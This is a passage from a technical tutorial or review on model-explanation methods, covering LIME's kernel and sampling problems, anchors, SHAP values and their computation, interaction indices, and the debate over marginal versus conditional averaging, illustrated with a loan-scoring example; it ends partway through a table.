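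Narrowing the kernel makes the explanation more local but can make the sampling problem much worse. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, consider a photograph divided into 20 patches, with a kernel width of 0.25, the default for images. A variant with one missing patch gets a weight of e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth of the original's. A variant with ten missing patches gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. If each patch has an even chance of disappearing, only about two variants in 100,000 have fewer than two patches missing, so almost every variant in the sample has negligible weight.

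The standard program also adds a penalty on large coefficients, which outweighs the error when the weights are tiny. In the loan model, suppose k is one ten-millionth and the sample contains each variant 1,000 times. A surrogate that always predicts 30 has a weighted squared error of only 0.13. The correct slopes of 20 and −30 would remove this error, but a penalty equal to the sum of their squares would add 1,300. The program therefore sets both slopes to almost zero.

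In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) call this the paradox of small bandwidth. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient in their explanation of a random forest trained on wine data was zero. On ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues found that LIME's surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the network's output at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. They also compared the 20 most important patches from different runs. At the default width, even with more than 2,000 samples, two runs had only about 11 of these patches in common (an overlap score of about 0.4).

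For tables, LIME's default kernel width seems to err in the other direction. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) give it as three quarters of the square root of the number of features, or 2.7 for a table with 13 features. They consider this too wide to count as local.

### What LIME converges to

Taking more samples removes the differences between runs. Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that, for any model, explanations of table data under the default weights settle on a fixed value as the sample grows. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a formula for the values that text explanations settle on, and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. But a stable value can still be misleading, because it depends on the settings.

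Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had earlier worked out these values for the easiest case, a linear model. Their result is partly reassuring because each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so a feature that doesn't affect the model's output gets a coefficient near zero. They confirmed this on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further features that had no effect, and LIME gave those eight coefficients of roughly zero.

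The features x₁ and x₂ matter equally, but their coefficients were 11.4 and −4.1. When the researchers reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation.

The cause is how LIME handles numbers in tables. By default, it divides each feature's range into four groups and records only whether a variant falls into the same group as the explained case. Suppose a score is 10 points times the applicant's income group, from 1 to 4. For an applicant in group 4, with all variants weighted equally, the coefficient is 40 − 20 = 20, because the other three groups average 20 points. For an applicant in group 2, the others average 26.7, so the coefficient is 20 − 26.7 = −6.7, even though a higher income always raises the score. The kernel changes these averages, and for some applicants there is a kernel width at which the poorer and richer variants cancel exactly, so income seems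 not to matter.

Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that, in general, the surrogate's prediction for the explained case stays wrong no matter how many samples the program takes. The loan model shows the same kind of error, which is 20(1 − p)² points, or 5 points with equal weights. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient, and they know of no well-founded rule for choosing the width. If LIME has these problems with a linear model, they expect worse with complicated ones.

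### Sampling closer to the case

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list nearly 50 variants of LIME and sort them by aim: making explanations more local, more faithful, easier to interpret, more stable or faster to compute. Half of the papers that propose these variants come without code, and many compare their method only with the original LIME, so it is hard to tell which variant is best.

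Tan and colleagues' method, GLIME, avoids tiny weights by drawing variants already close to the input. One version keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which is the p of the loan model, and then counts every sample equally. It gives the same answer as LIME with unlimited samples, but in the ImageNet tests it was stable after 200 to 400. Another version adds random noise to the pixels instead of removing patches, so the user does not have to choose a replacement colour. SmoothGrad is a special case of the same framework, and LIME with a different kernel can compute SHAP values.

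Sampling near the input also reduces the number of unrealistic variants. LIME's variants are often far from anything in the training data, as are those used for partial dependence plots. Tan and colleagues found that on ImageNet the distance from a photograph to its variants was about 70% of the photograph's norm, roughly the result of blacking out half the picture.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a method for classifiers, chooses its samples at the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It starts with points close to the explained case. For each one, it searches for a small change that flips the predicted class, and then for another that flips it back. This gives a pair of points just either side of the boundary, and the method fits the surrogate to many such pairs.

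They tested ABLE on 18 neural networks trained on six data sets. They measured fit by R², where 1 is a perfect fit, and stability by the overlap between the top five features before and after a slight change to the input.

| Method | Average fit | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| CALIME (realistic variants) | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| ABLE, best-fitting version | 0.906 | 0.915 |
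| ABLE, fastest version | 0.880 | 0.932 |

GLIME fitted better on photographs but not on these tables. CALIME, which is designed to preserve the causal relations between features when it creates variants, fitted better than LIME but was far less stable. It also took over 50 seconds per explanation, while LIME and the fastest version of ABLE usually took well under half a second.

ABLE's lead in fit is probably smaller than it looks, because Khadka and colleagues judged each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood was small, and a straight line fits almost any smooth model over a small enough distance. ABLE also explains something somewhat different from the prediction for one case. It is fitted at the decision boundary, so it describes how the decision changes, and the model may behave differently at the case itself. Suppose the lender requires 50 points, and the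 two loan features can take any value between 0 and 1. For the applicant with a job and a debt, the nearest point on the boundary is then someone with a job and a third of a debt. The slope for the job is 33 at that point and 20 at the applicant, while the slope for the debt is −30 at both.

### Curved surrogates and neural decision trees

A straight line cannot fit a curve, however well the samples are chosen. Shrestha and colleagues therefore use a surrogate made of hinge functions, which are zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line. The gradient of min(x, 1) is zero on the flat part, so it misses the effect of x there. But the function equals x − max(0, x − 1), so a single hinge is enough to reproduce it exactly. Products of hinges can represent interactions between features.

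Across five data sets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, the surrogate's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. Much of this gain came from sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that draws nearby samples in the same way but fits a straight line, reduced LIME's error by 47.0%, and the hinges reduced LEMON's error by a further 32%. The test points came from the kind of neighbourhood that both newer methods sample, which puts LIME at a disadvantage. Hinges did not always help. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at the default width, the error was 0.287 with hinges and 0.228 with LEMON's straight line.

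Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, start by fitting an ordinary decision tree near the explained case. They then replace its yes/no splits with gradual ones, and adjust the splits and the values at the ends of the branches together, as in training a neural network. They compare the resulting tree with a straight line and an ordinary tree on eight data sets. Fit is again measured by R², but stability here means the similarity between explanations from repeated runs.

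| Data set | Fit: line | Fit: tree | Fit: neural tree | Stability: line | Stability: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted better than the line on every data set except Ames Housing, seven of the eight. On California Housing, an ordinary tree provided most of the improvement. The line fitted badly there even though it was almost perfectly stable, so stability alone is a poor reason to trust an explanation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs may be useful, because it raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. But that would help only a user who runs the method many times and can tell which explanation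 is best.

They also measured how similar the explanation of each case was to those of its two nearest neighbours. Replacing the line with the neural tree raised this similarity from 0.812 to 0.915 on breast cancer data and lowered it from 0.834 to 0.794 on California Housing. They treat higher similarity as better because people expect similar cases to have similar explanations. But where features interact, as in the loan model, a faithful explanation has to differ between neighbouring cases.

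### Anchors

None of these surrogates comes with a statement of which other cases it applies to. LIME's authors proposed an alternative the same year, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). An anchor is a rule, such as "if the applicant has a debt, the lender refuses", that almost guarantees the model's decision whatever the values of the other features. Two numbers describe it:

- Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the explained case.
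- Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

Suppose again that the lender requires 50 points, so that it accepts only applicants with a job and no debt. The lender refuses the applicant with both a job and a debt, who scores 30. The rule "has a job" has a precision of only 50%, because the lender refuses half of the applicants with jobs. The rule "has a debt" has a precision of 100%, because applicants with debts score 10 or 30. It is therefore the anchor, with a coverage of 50%. For an accepted applicant, the anchor needs both conditions, "has a job" and "has no debt", so its coverage falls to 25%.

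A real model has too many possible inputs to check, so the program estimates precision by sampling. It builds the rule one condition at a time, each time choosing the one that raises precision most, until the rule is precise enough. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the aim formally as finding the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. According to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022), the default for τ is 0.95. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that for text, the standard program looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, because shorter rules tend to cover more.

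Unlike LIME's coefficients, an anchor thus specifies which other cases it applies to. For example, the rule "has a debt" also explains the refusal of an applicant with a debt and no job. However, the rule does not show amounts, such as how much clearing the debt would raise each applicant's score. It is also easy to misread as advice. A debt is enough for a refusal, but an applicant without a job who pays off the debt would score 20, and the lender would still refuse. Precision and coverage also depend on how the program samples. If the sample contains combinations that real applicants never have, a rule with 95% precision in the sample may be more or less reliable in practice.

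*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) measured anchors for several kinds of model based on decision trees. Every anchor's measured precision was above the 0.95 threshold. Coverage was relatively high for single trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting. When a model is complicated, a rule that is almost always right may apply to few cases besides the one it explains. For LightGBM, the paper's own rules covered more cases than anchors did on every data set it could test, though their precision was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9.

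## SHAP values and how they are computed, from 2017

With LIME, the user has to choose a kernel width, and for the loan applicant that choice decides whether the job or the debt ranks first. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) instead takes its weights from a theorem in game theory. It gives each feature a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. The shares add up to that difference, so SHAP values satisfy completeness.

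### Dividing a joint gain

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide its joint earnings when its members contribute unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, gives an example in which three men together win $1 for each correct answer by the highest scorer among them. The first man gets 5 right, the second gets 4 and the third gets none, so they win $5. Paying it all to the first man would ignore that the second could have earned $4 without him.

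Shapley's solution is to imagine the players joining one at a time in random order, and to pay each the average amount his arrival adds to the total. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second and $1 if he arrives after him, so he gets $3. The second adds $4 if he arrives before the first and nothing if he arrives after him, so he gets $2. The third adds nothing and gets nothing. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is any subset of the players.

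If v(S) is what coalition S can earn, the Shapley value of player i among n players is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of players in S and the sum runs over all coalitions that do not contain i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley derived this formula from a few requirements, or axioms. *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives his original three. Later accounts usually split one of them in two:

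- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total gain.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Additivity: if the players play two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each.

The proof that only one rule satisfies all four is short. In a game that pays a fixed amount if every member of some group is present, and nothing otherwise, players outside the group get nothing, and the members must split the amount equally because they are interchangeable. Every game is a sum of such games in exactly one way, so additivity determines the shares. The quiz pays 5 if the first man is present, plus 4 if the second is, minus 4 if both are. The first man therefore gets 5 − 2 = 3 and the second gets 4 − 2 = 2, as before.

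### From players to features

When this is applied to a prediction, the features are the players and v(S) is the prediction based only on the features in S. Lipovetsky and Conklin did something similar in 2001 for linear regression with correlated features. They trained a separate model on every subset of the features, which takes 1,024 models for ten features. In papers from 2010 and 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained individual predictions of any model. Their later method trains only one model, fills in absent features with values from the training data, and samples coalitions instead of trying them all.

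Lundberg and Lee showed how this work relates to other explanation methods. They considered all explanations of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods fit this description: LIME, two methods for neural networks (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation), and three that already used Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties:

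- Local accuracy: when all features are present, g returns the model's prediction. This is completeness, with φ₀ as the reference prediction.
- Missingness: an absent feature gets a value of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's value does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME, for example, generally lacks local accuracy. Its surrogate gave the loan applicant between 30 and 35 points, depending on the kernel, when the model's actual score was 30.

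The theorem takes the values of the coalitions as given, but these depend on how absent features are filled in. As with integrated gradients, the applicant with a job and a debt gets +30 and −20 against a baseline with neither, but +12.5 and −12.5 against the average. Both answers have all three properties, so the theorem doesn't determine which to use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averaging, but according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026), marginal averaging has since become the default in the most widely used software.

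Lundberg and Lee also asked online workers to divide the credit in two small problems, including the quiz, and found that the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The other problem was a sickness score of 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is (5 − 3) / 2 = +1. People may find this division fair, but anyone who takes "+1 for fever" to mean that curing the fever would lower the score is wrong, because curing it would raise the score from 2 to 5.

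### SHAP values for the loan applicants

For the applicant with a job and a debt, marginal averaging gives each coalition of features a value:

| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Job | 45 |
| Debt | 20 |
| Job and debt | 30 |

If the job comes first, it raises the prediction from 30 to 45, and the debt then lowers it to 30. If the debt comes first, it lowers the prediction from 30 to 20, and the job raises it back to 30. The job adds 15 in one order and 10 in the other, so its average contribution is +12.5. The debt subtracts the same amounts, so its average contribution is −12.5.

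These numbers combine two things that earlier methods show separately. The partial dependence curve for a job has a height of 45 for applicants who have one, which is 15 above the average. The curve for debt has a height of 20, which is 10 below. If the two features did not interact, these would be the SHAP values. The interaction contributes another −20 × ½ × ½ = −5 points for this applicant, and SHAP splits them equally:

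job = 15 − 2.5 = 12.5
debt = −10 − 2.5 = −12.5

This is the proof of Shapley's theorem applied to the loan model, with the interaction as a payment that requires both players.

The same calculation works for the other applicants. If an applicant has no job or no debt, the SHAP value for that feature measures the effect of not having it.

| Applicant | Score | Job status | Debt status | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
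| Job, debt | 30 | +12.5 | −12.5 | 0 |
| Job, no debt | 60 | +17.5 | +12.5 | +30 |
| No job, debt | 10 | −12.5 | −7.5 | −20 |
| No job, no debt | 20 | −17.5 | +7.5 | −10 |

The first applicant's SHAP values are large, but they sum to zero because the score equals the average. The sum would also be zero if no feature had any effect.

The table also shows how SHAP divides the 30 points the first applicant would gain by paying off the debt. The value for debt status changes from −12.5 to +12.5, which accounts for 25 points. The value for job status rises by the other 5, although the applicant's job status has not changed. Even an applicant who knows that SHAP compares with the average cannot work out the 30-point gain from the two values for the current application.

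### Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP

Two features have four coalitions, and each additional feature doubles that number. Twenty features have about a million, and 100 features have about 10³⁰. Each coalition's value is an average over the background data, so with 20 features and 100 background cases, explaining a single prediction can take about 100 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features, unless the model's structure makes the calculation easier.

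The simplest alternative is to draw random orderings of the features and average what each feature adds. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the values together by regression. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the predictions for different coalitions, but it uses no complexity penalty and gives each coalition the weight

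π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty coalition and the full one, which means that the fitted model must match both exactly. In the loan model, φ₀ must therefore be 30, and the values for the job and the debt must add up to 0. The two remaining coalitions have a weight of ½ each. If the job's value is x, the debt's is −x, and the regression minimises

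½ (45 − 30 − x)² + ½ (20 − 30 + x)²

The minimum is halfway between 15 and 10, at x = 12.5. This regression always returns the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition. In practice, the program uses a sample of the coalitions.

Unlike LIME's kernel, Kernel SHAP's gives as much weight to an input that keeps only one feature of the explained case as to one that keeps all but one. With ten features, coalitions of one and of nine each have a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of only 0.0014. A SHAP value is local in that it concerns one prediction, but most of the inputs used to compute it may be nothing like the explained case.

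Lundberg and Lee measured the sampling error on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and another that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP gave more accurate values than sampling feature orderings did with the same number of model runs. LIME's coefficients could differ substantially from the SHAP values.

Some models allow much faster methods. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. If income has a coefficient of 2 points per $1,000 and the applicant earns $5,000 more than average, income's SHAP value is +10 points.

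TreeSHAP calculates exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees. Only the features on the path to a leaf (an end point of the tree) determine whether a case reaches it, so the program never has to list coalitions of all the other features. In each tree, it tracks the total weight of the coalitions that would lead to each leaf. By additivity, a feature's value for a sum of trees is the sum of its values for each tree. Sarpong and Commey give the running time as proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D their depth. For 500 trees with 8 leaves each and a depth of 3, that is 36,000 steps, up to a constant factor, however many features the data contain. TreeSHAP has two versions that treat absent features differently, and their results differ when features are correlated.

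For neural networks, Deep SHAP passes contributions back through the layers, using DeepLIFT's rules to combine the SHAP values for small parts of the network. This is fast, but the results are generally approximate.

### Bounds on the exact values for neural networks

There is probably no shortcut like TreeSHAP for neural networks in general. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that calculating exact SHAP values for neural networks is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, which is thought to be harder than finding one. These proofs concern the worst case, so the calculation may still be manageable for many individual networks.

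Their own method, VeriSHAP, uses techniques that engineers developed to prove that a network behaves safely for a whole range of inputs. It works as follows:

1. Put all the coalitions in one group.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper limit on what the feature could add to any coalition in the group, without running the network on each.
3. Split the group in two, according to whether the coalitions contain some other feature, and calculate new limits for each half.
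4. Keep splitting, and add up the limits, weighting each group by its total Shapley weight. A group whose two limits are equal needs no further splitting.

In the loan model, the job adds between 10 and 15 points, so its SHAP value must lie in that range. Splitting by whether the debt is present gives two groups, in which the job adds exactly 10 and exactly 15 points. Each group has a weight of ½, so the SHAP value is 12.5. For a linear model, the lower and upper limits are equal before any split.

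Boetius and colleagues compared this with an optimised program that tries every coalition. They used networks trained on standard tabular datasets, 100 background cases and a time limit of 600 seconds. The table gives median times, and the percentages are the largest possible error relative to the network's output.

| Features | Every coalition | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
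|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| 25 | failed | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| 30 | failed | 49 s | 322 s | failed |
| 60 | failed | 13 s | failed | failed |

On three other data sets with fewer than 60 features, VeriSHAP could not find tight limits. But on a classifier of handwritten digits, it found the exact SHAP values for 64 image patches in 34 seconds, although there are more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. The network's output was the same for many of these coalitions, so VeriSHAP could handle large groups of them at once. The number of features is therefore a poor predictor of how difficult the computation is.

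Exact values can also be used to check the estimates that most people use. A single run of Kernel SHAP is much faster than VeriSHAP but does not show how large its error is. To measure that error on one data set, the researchers repeated the largest run that fitted in memory 100 times, which took 346 seconds, compared with the 25 seconds VeriSHAP took to calculate the exact values. They also found that a newer estimator, LeverageSHAP, was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, while another, TreeMSR, was very accurate on some data sets and much less so on others. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, for which exact values are still infeasible to compute.

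### Interactions and long texts

SHAP divides the effect of each interaction among the features involved, so a reader cannot recover the interaction from the SHAP values. An interaction index lists it separately. For the loan applicant, the Shapley-Taylor index for pairs gives +15 for the job, −10 for the debt and −5 for the combination. These add up to the applicant's difference from the average, which is zero. Other indices divide the credit differently. The older Shapley interaction index also gives −5 for the combination but leaves the single features at their SHAP values of +12.5 and −12.5, so its total is −5 rather than zero.

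The computation needed grows quickly with the size of the combinations. A text of 100 words has a few thousand pairs but about 75 million combinations of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) say in *SPEX* that earlier indices could handle only about 20 features, and they developed a method that handles about 1,000. One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one number to each word give positive values to both "never" and "fails", although the positive meaning comes from the combination.

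SPEX assumes that only a few of the possible interactions matter. It runs the language model many times on the same text with different words masked, and uses the outputs to work out which ones do. A random pattern of masks mixes the effects of many interactions, but if few matter, most mixtures contain only one important interaction. SPEX then changes the masks in a planned way, and whether the sign of that interaction's effect flips depends on which words belong to it. The sequence of signs identifies the words, the way an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

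Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about longer texts. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output when random words or sentences were removed. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the output up to about 20% better than methods without interactions. For one question about a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

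They also examined a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so pulling the lever would achieve nothing and might strain a muscle. Asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP assigned the most negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". These results are consistent with the model answering the familiar version of the problem, but testing that would require more variants of the question.

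SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by also using the fact that when a combination of words matters, smaller combinations of the same words usually matter too. In the paper's tests, on average more than 80% of the combinations formed by dropping one word from an important interaction were also important. Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model's outputs for masked texts and then reads the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe what the trees had learned.

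The tests used between 4,096 and 16,384 masked versions of a 256-word review. The method reduced the number of model runs by more than it reduced computing time, which fell about threefold for a small text classifier and fivefold for a model that matches images with captions. Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads, the components that pass information between words in a language model, in groups of 96. Each group needed 5,000 runs, which took about two and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor.

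The explanation describes the model only indirectly, through trees that imitate its behaviour on masked versions of one text. The interactions may be wrong if the trees imitate the model badly, which Butler and colleagues found happens when a large combination of words matters but the smaller combinations within it do not. A long list of interactions is also harder to read than one number per word. Like a SHAP value, an interaction between two words in one review may not hold in another review that contains them.

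In the SPEX tests, SHAP values predicted the outputs for masked texts worse than a constant guess. This is probably partly because random masks usually hide about half the words, and Kernel SHAP gives such coalitions very little weight. SHAP values divide the credit for one prediction among the features, and the theorem does not guarantee that they also predict the model's output when several features change.

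### Reading the standard plots

A waterfall plot shows the SHAP values for one case. It starts at the average prediction, adds a bar for each feature's SHAP value, and ends at the prediction for that case. For the first loan applicant, the plot rises from 30 to 42.5 for the job and falls back to 30 for the debt. The intermediate value of 42.5 is not anyone's prediction. It is lower than the average of 45 for people with a job because the job's SHAP value includes half of the interaction.

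A beeswarm plot shows many cases at once. Each feature has a row with one dot per case, positioned by the feature's SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value for that case. In the row for jobs, the dots would form four clusters, with applicants who have a job at +12.5 and +17.5 and the others at −12.5 and −17.5. Unlike a ranking of the features, the colours show the direction of the effect.

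A dependence plot puts one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. With marginal averaging, any vertical spread among cases with the same feature value comes from interactions or sampling error. If jobs and debts did not interact, every applicant with a job would be at exactly +15. Colouring the dots by debt would show which feature causes the spread.

### From local values to a global ranking

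The most common summary is a bar chart of each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. Without absolute values, positive and negative values would cancel. In the loan model, this mean is (12.5 + 17.5 + 12.5 + 17.5) / 4 = 15 for jobs and (12.5 + 12.5 + 7.5 + 7.5) / 4 = 10 for debts.

The chart correctly ranks jobs above debts for the population as a whole, but it omits much of what the local values showed. For example, it doesn't show that the two features have equally large effects on the first applicant's score. It also doesn't show the interaction, since the model 25 + 30a − 20b, which has none, gives the same two bars. A model in which a job lowered the score by the same amount would give the same bars too.

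Rare features also tend to rank low. Suppose one feature adds 50 points but only one applicant in 100 has it, while another adds 4 points and half of all applicants have it. If neither interacts with anything, their mean absolute SHAP values are 0.99 and 2, so the second ranks higher. A dangerous rule that affects only a few patients, like the one for asthma in the pneumonia model, could easily rank near the bottom of such a chart.

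People often use these rankings to decide which features to keep. Sarpong and Commey point to counterexamples showing that Shapley's axioms do not guarantee a good selection. They also describe SAGE, a method that divides a model's predictive performance, rather than its individual predictions, among the features. This is more relevant to choosing features, but the value assigned to each coalition of features still has to match the purpose of the selection.

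A ranking calculated from limited data is uncertain, and until recently no method existed for putting confidence intervals around mean absolute SHAP values. Whitehouse and colleagues provide one, but their target is the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which the trained model only estimates. Errors in that estimate do not cancel out when absolute values are averaged. If a useless feature mistakenly gets +2 for half the cases and −2 for the rest, its mean absolute value is 2, even though its signed average is zero.

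They add correction terms that cancel the main effect of such errors. The absolute value also causes a problem because its graph has a sharp corner at zero, where many SHAP values may lie. They replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| × tanh(β|φ|), which is close to |φ| except near zero, and raise β as the sample grows so that the difference disappears. With enough data, and under certain conditions, the resulting intervals contain the true value as often as they should. One condition is that taking some features from one person and the rest from another must give a combination that could occur in reality. This can fail when features are strongly correlated.

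## What SHAP assumes about missing and correlated features, from 2019

The loan applicant's SHAP values of +12.5 and −12.5 came from a population in which jobs and debts were independent. Suppose instead that, as in the earlier examples with correlated features, 40% of applicants have both a job and a debt, 40% have neither, 10% have only a job and 10% have only a debt. The average score falls from 30 to 27, because fewer applicants have a job without a debt, the combination that scores 60. The applicant with a job and a debt still scores 30, so the two SHAP values must now add up to +3.

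How they divide those 3 points depends on how the program fills in absent features:

| Known features | Marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 27 |
| Job | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 |
| Debt | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 |
| Job and debt | 30 | 30 |

With marginal averaging, the job adds 18 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is +14. The debt subtracts 7 or 15, so its value is −11. With conditional averaging, the job adds 9 or 4 and the debt subtracts 1 or 6, so the values are +6.5 and −3.5. These are closer to zero because learning that an applicant has a job also makes a debt more likely, and the two effects partly cancel.

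Both pairs of numbers add up to 3 and satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, which don't specify how to fill in absent features. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi compared several ways to fill them in and focused on using a single baseline.

### The case for marginal averaging

Conditional averaging can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. The average prediction is ½. When both features are 1, knowing either one is enough to work out the prediction, so conditional averaging gives each +¼. Marginal averaging gives x₁ the full +½ and x₂ nothing.

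This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because in the game that conditional averaging sets up, x₂ adds information about x₁. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore proposed a stricter requirement, called Dummy, that applies to the model itself. If changing a feature never changes the output, whatever the other features are, that feature must get zero. Marginal averaging meets this requirement, but conditional averaging does not.

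Janzing and colleagues also make a causal argument, which separates an applicant's real circumstances from the numbers typed into the model. Getting a job may lead to a debt, but typing a 1 in the box for "job" does not change the value in the box for "debt". To find out how the inputs affect the output, the other boxes should therefore keep their usual mix of values, which is marginal averaging. The argument relies only on the fact that a program's inputs determine its output, so it requires no knowledge of how jobs and debts affect each other.

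Their experiments are less persuasive than this argument. They defined a feature's correct attribution in a linear model as its coefficient times its value's distance from the average, and found that marginal values came much closer to this than conditional values did. But marginal averaging gives exactly that number for any linear model, so their definition guaranteed that marginal values would do better.

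Sundararajan and Najmi found another oddity that affects both kinds of averaging. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, and the features are independent and each either 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ is 2 in half of them, then when both are 2, x₁ gets a SHAP value of +0.1 and x₂ gets +0.5, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi regarded this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with it, since a value further from its average explains more of the prediction's difference from the average. Their view seems right, but it is another reason to read SHAP values as describing the data as well as the model.

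### The case for conditional averaging

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take a coalition's value to be the best guess someone could make at the prediction knowing only the coalition's features. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. For an applicant known to have a job, that guess is 36, and the marginal figure of 45 would be too high on average. Aas and colleagues warn that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

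Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed several ways to estimate conditional averages. One treats the features as normally distributed, which gives a formula for the missing ones. Another uses real cases from the training data and gives more weight to those that resemble the explained case on the known features. This second method works well when few features are known, but hardly any training case closely matches another on many features at once, so they suggest switching to a formula when more than about three are known. In simulations with correlated features, their estimates were closer to the true conditional values than ordinary Kernel SHAP's were. Like the experiments on the other side of the debate, these simulations judged accuracy against the quantity the researchers had already chosen to measure.

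The best-known objection to marginal averaging is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. This is the extrapolation problem of partial dependence plots again. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, shows how much damage it can do, using a model whose second feature records only whether the first is positive. If x₁ is normally distributed around zero, x₂ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is x₁ for negative values and 2x₁ for positive ones. Several models can produce these predictions:

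- The formula x₁ + x₁x₂, which continues both straight lines into the impossible regions.
- A decision tree that splits on x₂ first, and whose predictions level off at the edge of the data.
- A tree that uses only x₁.

No real case could tell these models apart. The average prediction is about 0.4 for each, and a case with x₁ = −2 gets a prediction of −2, so the SHAP values have to add up to −2.4:

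| Model | Marginal: x₁ | Marginal: x₂ | Conditional: x₁ | Conditional: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −2.7 | +0.3 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
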